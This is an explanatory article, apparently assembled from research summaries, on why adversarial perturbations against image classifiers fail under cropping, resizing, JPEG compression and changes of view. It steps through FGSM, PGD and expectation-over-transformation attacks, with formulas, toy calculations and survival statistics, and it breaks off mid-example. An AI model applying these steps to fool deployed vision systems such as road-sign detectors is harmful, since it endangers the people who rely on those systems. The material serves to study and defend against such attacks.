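# Why adversarial attacks on image classifiers are fragile: small image changes, limited knowledge of the classifier, and transfer between models

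## What is an adversarial example, and what might an attacker know about the classifier?

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a classifier mislabels it. The change is called a perturbation. A classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered randomly chosen photographs by amounts that people can hardly notice and got AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, to label them "ostrich". Some of their altered images also fooled networks other than the one they had attacked.

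Random changes do far less damage than adversarial ones. When Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, about half still got the right label. Perturbations computed for a particular network, at roughly a sixteenth of that noise's strength, reduced its accuracy to zero. The damage depends on the direction of the change, and finding a damaging direction takes information about the classifier.

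### From pixels to a margin

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, with three values per pixel for red, green and blue. In the usual 8-bit format, each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. Many classifiers for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. The network passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, using weights learned in training, and produces one score for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

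The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The classifier mislabels the image when the margin falls below zero. Most attacks use a related quantity, the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. The loss is close to zero when that probability is near one, and it grows as the probability shrinks.

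Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, using backpropagation to compute how the loss changes with each weight. Backpropagation can also compute how the loss changes with each pixel value. The result, called the gradient with respect to the image, has one number per pixel value, which is positive where brightening that value would raise the loss and negative where darkening it would. This gradient is specific to one network and one image, and it is strictly accurate only for very small changes.

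Recent papers tend to test both convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and combines information from all of them, starting in the first layer. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), for example, tests a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

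### The attack as an optimisation problem

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, give the usual formal definition. Write x for the original image, y for its correct label and L for the loss. The attacker looks for the image x′ that solves

maximise L(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

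The images within distance ε of the original form a "ball" around it, and ε is the perturbation budget. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. Most later work instead fixes ε in advance, which makes attacks easier to compare.

The definition needs a way to measure distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. Papers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the full range. On the original scale, a value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, stopped at 16 steps because people perceive such changes only as slight noise, if at all.

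The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Limiting it caps the total change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. One common benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a set of images of 32 by 32 pixels, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An attacker can use that budget to move each of the image's 3,072 values by a little over 2 steps, or to move a single value by about 128 steps, half the range. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 rules out such a large change to one value but allows much more change overall, up to an ℓ2 length of about 1.7 on the same image.

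Neither norm closely matches how people perceive differences between images. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced attacks for both norms and for a third that counts altered pixels, states that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly. Budgets such as 8/255 are conventions, and a perturbation within the budget may still be visible in a smooth area such as sky.

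### One step, many steps, and a random start

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only whether each of its entries is positive or negative. Every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attacker can ignore the sizes of the entries because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel value separately, so there is no reason to move any value by less than ε. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, the attacker then clips the result so that every value stays within the valid range of 0 to 255.

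A toy case shows the arithmetic. Take an "image" of three pixel values, 120, 80 and 100, and a classifier with two classes whose margin is

0.02 × 120 − 0.01 × 80 + 0.03 × 100 − 4.2 = 0.4

The classifier assigns the correct label, with a probability of about 60%. Raising the first or third value would raise the margin and lower the loss, while raising the second would do the opposite, so the signs of the loss gradient are minus, plus, minus. With ε = 8, FGSM changes the image to 112, 88 and 92, and the label flips because the margin becomes 2.24 − 0.88 + 2.76 − 4.2 = −0.08. With ε = 6, the margin would have stayed positive, at 0.04, and the attack would have failed.

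For the same image, an ℓ2 attacker would instead change the three values by about −5.7, +2.9 and −8.6, which is the shortest perturbation that brings the margin to zero. The changes are in proportion to the weights because ℓ2 limits their combined size, so it is most effective to make the largest changes where the classifier is most sensitive.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why tiny changes are enough by adding up their effects across the image. If a score depends on n pixel values in a roughly linear way, with weights of average size m, an attacker who changes each value by ε in the right direction can shift the score by about ε × m × n. For a fixed ε, this shift grows with the number of pixel values. Suppose an image has 150,528 values, and moving any one of them by one step changes the score by 0.00001. Moving every value 8 steps in the right direction then shifts the score by about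 12. If the directions are random, the shift is typically about 0.03, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel.

Real networks are not linear, so the gradient changes as the image moves. The iterated version, I-FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced as the "basic iterative method", therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) ), starting from x₀ = x

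"Clip" moves any value outside the budget or the valid range to the nearest permitted one. In the toy case, four steps of 2 take the margin from 0.4 to 0.28, 0.16, 0.04 and −0.08. FGSM reaches the same end point because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere. In a deep network, a pixel may need to reverse direction partway through, and iterating helps a lot. Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. FGSM fooled it on 49.2% of the images and ten-step I-FGSM on 99.6%.

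Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update and differs mainly in starting from a random point inside the ball. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested whether an unlucky start could make the attack miss a much better adversarial example. They ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, though their evidence came from two small datasets and was not a proof. None of these methods guarantees that the image it produces will fool the classifier.

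### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

The attacks so far are untargeted: any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, t. The formula barely changes, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) shows by setting the two versions of FGSM side by side. The attacker now steps downhill on the loss for the target instead of uphill on the loss for the correct label:

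x′ = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

A targeted attack is strictly harder than an untargeted one, because every targeted success is also an untargeted success, but not vice versa. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore also aimed for the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, so that a dog might be classified as an aeroplane. Success rates for the two kinds of attack are not comparable, so a rate is hard to interpret unless it is labelled "targeted" or "untargeted".

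### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training hardens a network by attacking its current version at each training step and training it on the resulting images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on handwritten digits and cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. In Mądry and colleagues' formulation, the attacker picks the perturbation that maximises the loss, and the developer picks the weights that minimise that maximum. With PGD as the attack, their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy in 2017. The best adversarially trained models that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found on the RobustBench leaderboard reach 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 62.12% on ImageNet at 4/255 against AutoAttack, a tougher set of four attacks. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. That ImageNet model labels 78.80% of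 them correctly, compared with 91% for the best ordinary model, although part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) adds that a network can overfit to the kind of attack used in training. The procedure also takes a lot of computation because every training image needs its own attack. Developers limit this by using shorter attacks, and the ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained against PGD with only three steps.

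### What the attacker can see

FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD all need the gradient, which can't be computed without the network's weights. An attack with such access is called white-box. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, calls such access a very strong assumption and justifies it as a test against the worst case. Outsiders usually have less access. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes several levels of restricted access and matches them to commercial services as they worked at the time. The table places these levels between full access and none.

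| What the attacker has | Kind of attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | White-box attack | A network with public weights, such as ResNet-50 |
| Scores for all classes | Query attack | Clarifai's detector of indecent images, which returned a probability |
| Scores for a few top classes | Query attack | Google Cloud Vision, which returned at most ten classes with "confidence scores" |
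| The label alone | Query attack | Google Photos, which attached labels without scores |
| No access | Transfer attack | A classifier that the attacker cannot test beforehand |

Each row removes something that the attacker in the row above could use. An attacker who sees only the scores, but sees all of them, can't compute the gradient but can estimate it by changing the image slightly and measuring how the scores change. If the classifier returns only the top few scores, the class of interest may not be among them. If it returns only a label, most small changes reveal nothing, because the label stays the same until the image crosses the boundary between two classes. An attacker with no access must compute the perturbation on another classifier, the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the intended one, the victim. Much of the literature calls both query and transfer attacks "black-box"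 attacks.

Queries also take time and cost money. Clarifai charged $2.40 or more per thousand queries in 2018, so an attack that needed a million queries would have cost at least $2,400.

The rows are ordered by how much information the attacker has, which does not always match how well attacks perform. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) built the strongest attack then known for the setting where the attacker sees only a few top scores, but it did worse than existing attacks that used only the label. Researchers had put less work into the top-score setting. Suya and colleagues also argue that feedback is only one dimension of what an attacker knows. They add whether the attacker can query interactively and how much useful data the attacker holds, such as images like those in the training set. NIST's taxonomy also has an intermediate case, the "gray-box" attacker, who may know a network's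 architecture but not its weights.

In practice, attackers may not compute gradients at all. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images.

### Three ways for a working attack to fail

A white-box attack produces a perturbation fitted to one exact grid of pixel values and one exact set of weights. Outside the laboratory, the image may change before it reaches the classifier, because many systems crop, resize or compress their inputs. Experiments often leave this step out. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, for instance, the attacks alter the network's final input, after resizing and cropping, so neither step can disrupt the perturbation. The attacker may also see only scores or labels instead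 of a gradient, and may run out of queries before finding a perturbation that works. Or the attacker may compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a different classifier from the victim. Because the two have different weights, and so different gradients, a step that lowers the margin on the surrogate may hardly change it on the victim.

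## Why does cropping, resizing or compressing an adversarial image often undo the attack?

In 2017 OpenAI published a photograph of a cat with a perturbation that made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, label it "desktop computer". Enlarging the image by a factor of 1.002 changed the label back to "tabby cat". Inception v3 takes images 299 pixels wide, so this zoom moves the pixels at the edge by about 0.3 of a pixel and leaves the centre in place.

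Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, ran similar checks on a photograph of a dog that ResNet-50 labelled "Labrador retriever". A targeted FGSM attack changed the label to "tennis ball", with a probability of 75.65%. Cropping one row of pixels lowered that probability to 50.25%, and cropping slightly more changed the label to "golden retriever", another dog breed. Rotating the image by one degree restored "Labrador retriever". Brightening it by 50% made almost no difference, and it took a 100% increase to remove the wrong label. These results come from a single image, so they don't show how often such reversals happen.

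### The destruction rate

Kurakin and colleagues had already introduced a measure for this in 2016, which they called the destruction rate. It covers only the images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, here called the fooled images:

destruction rate = fooled images that get their correct label back after the transformation ÷ all fooled images

If an attack fools a classifier on 400 images, and blurring restores the correct label on 300 of them, the destruction rate is 75%. If blurring changes one wrong label to another, the attack still counts as having survived. The rate therefore understates how often blurring defeats targeted attacks, because an attacker who wanted "aeroplane" and got "kite" has failed too.

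Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16, and then altered the attacked images. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the adversarial examples from iterative attacks, though no transformation destroyed all of them. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the examples from FGSM and I-FGSM, and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely class.

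They also printed adversarial examples on an office printer and photographed the pages by hand with a phone, in ordinary indoor light. Software then cut the images out of the photographs and passed them to the classifier. The destruction rates for randomly chosen images were:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| I-FGSM | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
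| I-FGSM aimed at the least likely class | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |

Each figure is based on at most 102 images, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, larger perturbations generally survived better, and FGSM, the crudest of the three attacks, survived best at every perturbation size.

Resizing has a similar effect. Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, enlarged adversarial images from 299 to 399 pixels, shrank them to 199 and returned them to 299. On the network used to create the images, PGD changed the label on 99% of them before resizing and 36% afterwards. FGSM fell only from 71% to 46%, so it was weaker than PGD before resizing but stronger afterwards. MI-FGSM, an iterative attack that carries over part of each step's direction to the next, fell from 99% to 63%.

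### Query attacks after JPEG compression

These attacks all use gradients. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) instead tested four attacks that query the classifier and learn from its scores. With each attack, they made 150 adversarial examples from cat photographs, aiming to make a ResNet152V2 label them "dog". The budget was large, at 0.1 of the pixel range, or about 25 steps. They then compressed the images with JPEG and counted an image as surviving if its dog score fell by less than 0.05.

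SimBA tries changes to individual pixel values and keeps those that help the attack. SimBA-DCT does the same with wave patterns instead of single pixels. Square Attack places coloured squares at random positions. ECLIPSE, which Panebianco and colleagues designed themselves, estimates a gradient from the scores and blurs that gradient before each step.

| Attack | Survived (lost less than 0.05) | Lost less than 0.3 | Median loss |
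|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 89.33% | 0.15 |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 26.67% | 0.50 |
| SimBA | 2.00% | 4.00% | 0.50 |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 4.67% | 0.50 |

In whole images, the survivors number 28, 23, 3 and 2 out of 150, so ECLIPSE's lead over Square Attack is five images.

"Survival" here depends on how much the score drops, not on whether the label changes. Under the stricter threshold, an image whose dog score drops from 0.95 to 0.85 does not count as a survivor, even though it still fools the classifier. The looser threshold can count images that no longer fool it. ECLIPSE stops once the dog score passes 0.5, so an image that then loses 0.29 may end up near 0.21, where "cat" could easily be the top label again. Panebianco and colleagues still describe the 89% as successful attacks. Their figures are better for comparing the four attacks than for judging how many compressed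 images would fool the classifier.

### Attacks that stop just past the boundary

One reason for these losses is that many attacks stop as soon as the label changes. In the three-pixel example in the previous section, FGSM moved the margin from 0.4 to −0.08, a shift of 0.48. A transformation that removes a little over a sixth of that shift makes the margin positive again. The ℓ2 attack in the same example brought the margin exactly to zero, so removing any of its shift makes the margin positive.

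In *From Attack to Defense*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) explain their results with query attacks in this way. They tested three mild preprocessors: rounding colours to fewer levels, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and JPEG compression at quality 75. In one case they used HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the classifier's output labels and searches for the smallest perturbation that works. It made ResNet-152 label an airship "sea cucumber" with 63% probability. Rounding the colours restored "airship" at 68%, and the median filter and JPEG each restored it at nearly 100%.

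The SimBA results are harder to explain this way. Juraev and colleagues say that SimBA also stops at the boundary, yet none of their preprocessors reduced its success much, whereas Panebianco and colleagues found that JPEG compression ruined nearly every SimBA image. The two teams measured different things. Juraev and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, while Panebianco and colleagues aimed for the label "dog" and measured how much the score fell. Juraev and colleagues also used a larger step setting (0.5 against 0.1), which may have moved their images further past the boundary.

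Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because I-FGSM, as Kurakin and colleagues ran it, takes a fixed number of steps whether or not the label has already changed. They also repeated the photograph test with images that the classifier mislabelled with a probability of at least 80%. If low confidence in the wrong label were the only weakness, these images should have survived more often. At ε = 16, the destruction rate did fall for FGSM, from 12.5% to 5.1%. But it rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for I-FGSM, and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the version aimed at the least likely class. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", combinations of exact pixel values that do not survive printing and photographing.

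### Perturbations that alternate from pixel to pixel

A toy example shows how such a combination can work and why it breaks so easily. Take an invented classifier whose input is a single row of 1,000 pixels, with values between 0 and 1. Its margin is the sum of two parts:

- A coarse part, which depends on differences between large light and dark areas. For this image it equals 0.2.
- A fine part, in which the classifier multiplies the pixels by weights of +0.01, −0.01, +0.01, −0.01 and so on, and adds up the results. In a smooth image neighbouring pixels are almost equal, so the terms cancel and this part is about zero.

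The margin is therefore 0.2, and the label is correct. An attacker with ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, lowers every pixel with a positive weight and raises every pixel with a negative one. This reduces the margin by 0.01 × 0.0314 per pixel, or 0.314 across all 1,000 pixels. The coarse part does not change, because the increases and decreases cancel over any large area. The margin falls to 0.2 − 0.314 = −0.114, so the label is now wrong.

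| Change to the adversarial image | Coarse part | Effect of the perturbation | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | −0.314 | −0.114 |
| Average each pixel with its neighbour | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Shift the row by one pixel | 0.2 | +0.314 | 0.514 |
| Brighten all pixels equally | 0.2 | −0.314 | −0.114 |
| Halve the contrast | 0.1 | −0.157 | −0.057 |

Averaging a pixel that the attacker lowered with one that the attacker raised cancels the perturbation. Shifting the image by one pixel puts every lowered pixel under a negative weight and every raised pixel under a positive one, ignoring the pixel that drops off the end. The perturbation now supports the correct label, and the margin is larger than before the attack. Brightening adds the same amount under positive and negative weights, so the added amounts cancel out. Lowering the contrast shrinks the whole margin without changing its sign.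 This agrees with measurements by Kurakin and colleagues, who found that blur and compression destroy many adversarial examples, while changes in brightness and contrast destroy few.

A zoom both shifts and averages pixels, because the new pixels fall between the old ones and take blended values. Suppose a perturbation forms a perfect checkerboard on an image 299 pixels wide, and the classifier's weights form the same pattern. With simple linear blending, OpenAI's zoom of 1.002 would shift the pixels enough to remove about half of the perturbation's effect. In the toy example, losing 37% of the effect would be enough to restore the label.

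Real perturbations contain both fine and coarse patterns, and the proportions affect how well an attack survives. ECLIPSE blurs the gradient, which makes neighbouring pixels move in the same direction. When Panebianco and colleagues removed only this step, the number of images that survived JPEG compression fell from 28 to 1 out of 150, and the median loss rose from 0.15 to 0.36. They also attribute Square Attack's relatively good result to its coarse pattern.

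SimBA-DCT does not fit this explanation. According to the same study, it mostly changes broad patterns, which should survive compression, yet it had the fewest images of the four attacks that still fooled the classifier afterward. This may be because its images are only slightly past the classifier's decision boundary.

The different transformations seem to have something in common. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), attacks designed to withstand random noise also survived rotation, blur and JPEG compression better than ordinary attacks, even though they weren't designed for those changes.

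### What JPEG removes

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It stores the strength of each pattern, rounded to the nearest multiple of a step size. The step size is generally larger for fine patterns, which people notice less, and it increases at lower quality settings.

Suppose that a perturbation raises the strength of a fine pattern from 3 to 11, and that the step size is 40. Both numbers round to 0, so the perturbation disappears. If a coarse pattern with a step size of 10 changes by the same amount, the 3 rounds to 0 and the 11 to 10, so the change survives. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs against deepfake generators, reports that at quality 50 the flat tone keeps about 95% of its strength, the broadest patterns 80–90% and the finest only 15–20%.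 *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) identifies this loss of fine detail as the main reason both formats weaken FGSM and I-FGSM.

Rounding also helps explain why larger perturbations survive better, since a large enough change makes a value round to a different multiple of the step size. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, used FGSM to attack OverFeat, an ImageNet network, and compressed the attacked images at JPEG quality 75. The network labelled 58% of unaltered images correctly.

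| FGSM budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after JPEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 23% | 48% |
| 5/255 | 11% | 26% |
| 10/255 | 9% | 17% |

They then tested whether any change of the same size would also undo the attack. For each adversarial image at 1/255, they took the changes that JPEG had made, shuffled them randomly among the pixels and added them to the image. Accuracy fell from 23% to 7%. JPEG therefore helps because of the particular changes it makes, not just their size.

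Compression can undo much more of a PGD attack. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) put a JPEG step in front of a ResNet-50. The combination labelled 70.3% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, and still labelled 60.8% correctly under a PGD attack at 8/255 that ignored the JPEG step. Under FGSM at a slightly larger budget, JPEG had brought OverFeat's accuracy back to only 17%. The networks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it agrees with the photograph and resizing results, where the iterative attack also lost more of its effect. The protection depends on the attack not accounting for JPEG, because one designed around the JPEG step cut accuracy to 0.24%.

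### Small shifts also change the labels of ordinary images

A tiny shift can change a classifier's label even if nobody has attacked the image. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They cropped each photograph in the usual way, moved the crop by one pixel and compared the two labels. For VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the label changed on between 5% and 14% of the images, depending on the network and the software package it came from. When they shrank the photographs, placed them on a black background and moved them by one pixel, the label changed on close to 30% of the images for some networks.

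Shifting an image can change a convolutional network's filter responses, rather than just moving them, because most of these networks subsample, which means that some layers keep only every second response. Without subsampling, the responses would move with the image, since the network applies the same filters everywhere. Suppose a filter responds only when an edge lies exactly at its centre. If the layer keeps the even positions, an edge at position 10 produces a response and the same edge at position 11 produces none. The effect builds up over many layers. InceptionResNetV2 subsamples by a total factor of 60 in each direction, so its responses are guaranteed to move with the image for only about one shift in 3,600.

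Developers train such networks on randomly placed crops, which should teach them to ignore small shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that this works mainly for images that resemble the training photographs, where the subject tends to be in the middle and fill the frame. One-pixel shifts hardly ever changed the label of such images, but they changed the label of the least typical images almost 30% of the time, even with ordinary cropping.

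Newer networks are less sensitive to small shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) moved the crop by one pixel in a random direction. ResNet-50 kept the same label 94.5% of the time, and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a very large collection of images, kept it 97.6% of the time. With the worst one-pixel shift an adversary could choose, the figures fell to 86.5% and 93.5%. The networks' internal descriptions of the images were less stable than the labels. For DINOv2 and a similar model, some one-pixel shift changed the description of about 40% of images so much that a different photograph became the closest match.

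Changes to the architecture can remove most of this sensitivity to shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports that a small vision transformer gave the same label after 83.7% of random whole-pixel shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. A version redesigned to reduce subsampling errors gave the same label after 99.2% of shifts, with the same accuracy.

This instability is too weak to explain why transformations undo attacks. A one-pixel shift changes ResNet-50's label for about one ordinary image in twenty, while resizing undid nearly two thirds of PGD's successes in Dong and colleagues' test. An arbitrary change of label would also rarely produce the correct one out of 1,000 classes. But the instability does mean that a transformation can introduce new errors, which the destruction rate misses because it counts only images that had fooled the classifier.

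Compression has the same drawback. Dziugaite and colleagues found that JPEG also lowered, on average, the probability that OverFeat gave to its top label on unaltered photographs. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, argue that compression discards information, which shrinks the margin of a clean image. Compressing after the attack may remove enough of the perturbation to make up for the smaller margin, but compressing before it leaves the attacker with less margin to overcome. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, FGSM cut ResNet-18's accuracy to 23.4% on uncompressed images and to 8.5% on images compressed beforehand.

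The strength of the compression also matters. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) covers detectors that tell AI-generated images from real ones. JPEG compression at quality 90 made these detectors slightly more accurate under attack. They did worse with stronger compression because the damage to the images outweighed the damage to the perturbations.

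## Can an attack be made to survive such changes, and can random changes serve as a defence?

In July 2017 four researchers at the University of Illinois argued that this fragility protects self-driving cars. A camera on a moving car sees a road sign from many distances and angles. If a perturbation works from only a few of them, the car still reads the sign correctly in most video frames and can rely on the majority reading. The argument set off a public dispute over whether anyone could build a perturbation that works from nearly every view.

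### The stop-sign dispute

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) attacked YOLO, a detector that locates objects in a scene as well as labelling them. They perturbed 100 photographs of stop signs so that YOLO would miss the signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. For the iterative attack, the destruction rate was 32% at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres. YOLO found the sign in only 28 of the 100 unaltered prints at 1.5 metres, so the 86% figure is based on few signs.

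Distance did not always weaken the attack. When Lu and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations on a traffic-sign classifier instead, the destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres. They attributed this to coarser patterns, which a camera can capture from further away, though the 22% was only two signs out of nine. They also fixed large printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it. YOLO misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and classified it correctly in all the others.

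None of these perturbations was designed to survive a change of view, and Lu and colleagues ended by asking whether anyone could make one that would. OpenAI replied within five days, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self driving cars*. In *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) presented a version of the cat photograph that Inception v3 mislabels at every zoom level in a chosen range, and another that also survives rotation, shifting and noise.

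The reply showed that a change of view does not protect a classifier, but it did not involve a detector, a road sign or a moving car. Lu and colleagues pressed this point in October 2017 in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Another team had already built stop signs that fooled a classifier from various distances and angles, but had cropped each picture to the sign and resized it before classifying it. Lu and colleagues argued that this removes most of the effect of distance and angle. Two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, found the same signs in the uncropped videos about as well as ordinary ones. Detectors also place their boxes imprecisely, so a perturbation would have to survive small shifts in the sign's position within the box.

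In December, three of the four researchers reported fooling the detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They took frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs and computed one pattern that lowered the detector's average score across all of them. Three such patterns worked reliably when pasted digitally into videos. When printed as signs, two of them fooled Faster R-CNN only occasionally, while the third, which altered the sign most heavily, did so more often.

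Later attacks on detectors also needed conspicuous changes. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes its own perturbations as overt and says a person would probably notice them. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey, explains that the changes are conspicuous because the camera has to be able to register them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects that an attacker would find it easier to put a bag over the sign or knock it over than to make such large changes. Lu and colleagues were therefore wrong to hope that changing views would defeat attacks altogether, but the attacks that eventually fooled detectors needed more than slight changes to the signs.

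### Averaging over transformations

Athalye and Sutskever (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method behind OpenAI's images, called expectation over transformation, or EOT. An ordinary targeted attack maximises the probability of the target label t for one exact image. EOT maximises an average over many altered versions of it:

maximise the average over g of log P(t | g(x′)), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

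Here g is a transformation drawn at random from a range the attacker chooses, such as all zooms between 1 and 5. Maximising this average is the same as minimising the average loss for t.

The logarithm favours perturbations that work in every view. Suppose one perturbation gives the target a probability of 0.98 in one view and 0.02 in another, while a second perturbation gives it 0.5 in both. The average probability is 0.5 for both perturbations, but the average log-probability is about −1.97 for the first and −0.69 for the second, so the second scores higher under EOT.

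The attacker can't compute the average over every possible transformation, but can estimate its gradient from a sample, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Each step of the attack runs as follows:

1. Draw several transformations at random, say ten.
2. Apply each one to the current image and compute the classifier's loss for the target label.
3. Backpropagate through the classifier and the transformation, which gives a gradient for the pixels of the untransformed image.
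4. Average the ten gradients.
5. Move the image a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss, and clip it to the budget.

Each step uses ten new transformations, so it takes about ten times as much computation as a step of PGD. An attack of 1,000 steps takes 10,000 gradient computations for one image.

Athalye and Sutskever tried to make Inception v3 label the cat "oil filter" at every zoom from 1 to 5, with a budget of 0.05, or about 13 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Plain PGD worked only at zoom 1. PGD against a fixed set of zooms (1, 2, 3, 4 and 5) worked at those five but not between them. EOT worked across the whole range because it drew new zooms at each step.

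A 2018 version of the paper, by Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok, extends the method to solid objects. The attacker changes an object's surface colours, and the transformations include simulating photographs of it from random viewpoints. The table gives the share of views in which the classifier chose the target label.

| Test | Changes of view | Target label |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 digital images | Zoom of 0.9 to 1.4, rotation up to 22.5° either way, shifts, brightness, noise | 96.4% |
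| 200 simulated 3D objects | Any rotation, small changes of distance and position, different backgrounds | 83.4% |
| 3D-printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100 photographs from different viewpoints | 82% |
| 3D-printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100 photographs from different viewpoints | 59% |

This is a strict measure of success, because a random guess would hit the target once in a thousand times. In most of the views that missed the target, the classifier was still wrong, and it often chose something related to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle. The results are stronger evidence against Lu and colleagues on angle than on distance. The attack was designed for camera distances between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a ratio of 1.2, whereas the two distances in the stop-sign test differed by a factor of three.

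### Why a wider range takes a larger perturbation

Each added transformation is one more condition that the perturbation has to meet. A perturbation that works under rotation, shifting and zooming also works under rotation alone, but one that works under rotation may fail when the image is also shifted or zoomed. Adding transformations therefore never reduces the size of the smallest perturbation that survives them all, and usually increases it.

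The invented classifier from the previous section shows how much larger. Its fine part gives a row of 1,000 pixels alternating weights of +0.01 and −0.01. Suppose its coarse part gives each pixel in the left half of the row a weight of +0.002 and each pixel in the right half −0.002. The left half of the image is lighter than the right half by 0.2, so the coarse part is 500 × 0.002 × 0.2 = 0.2, as before.

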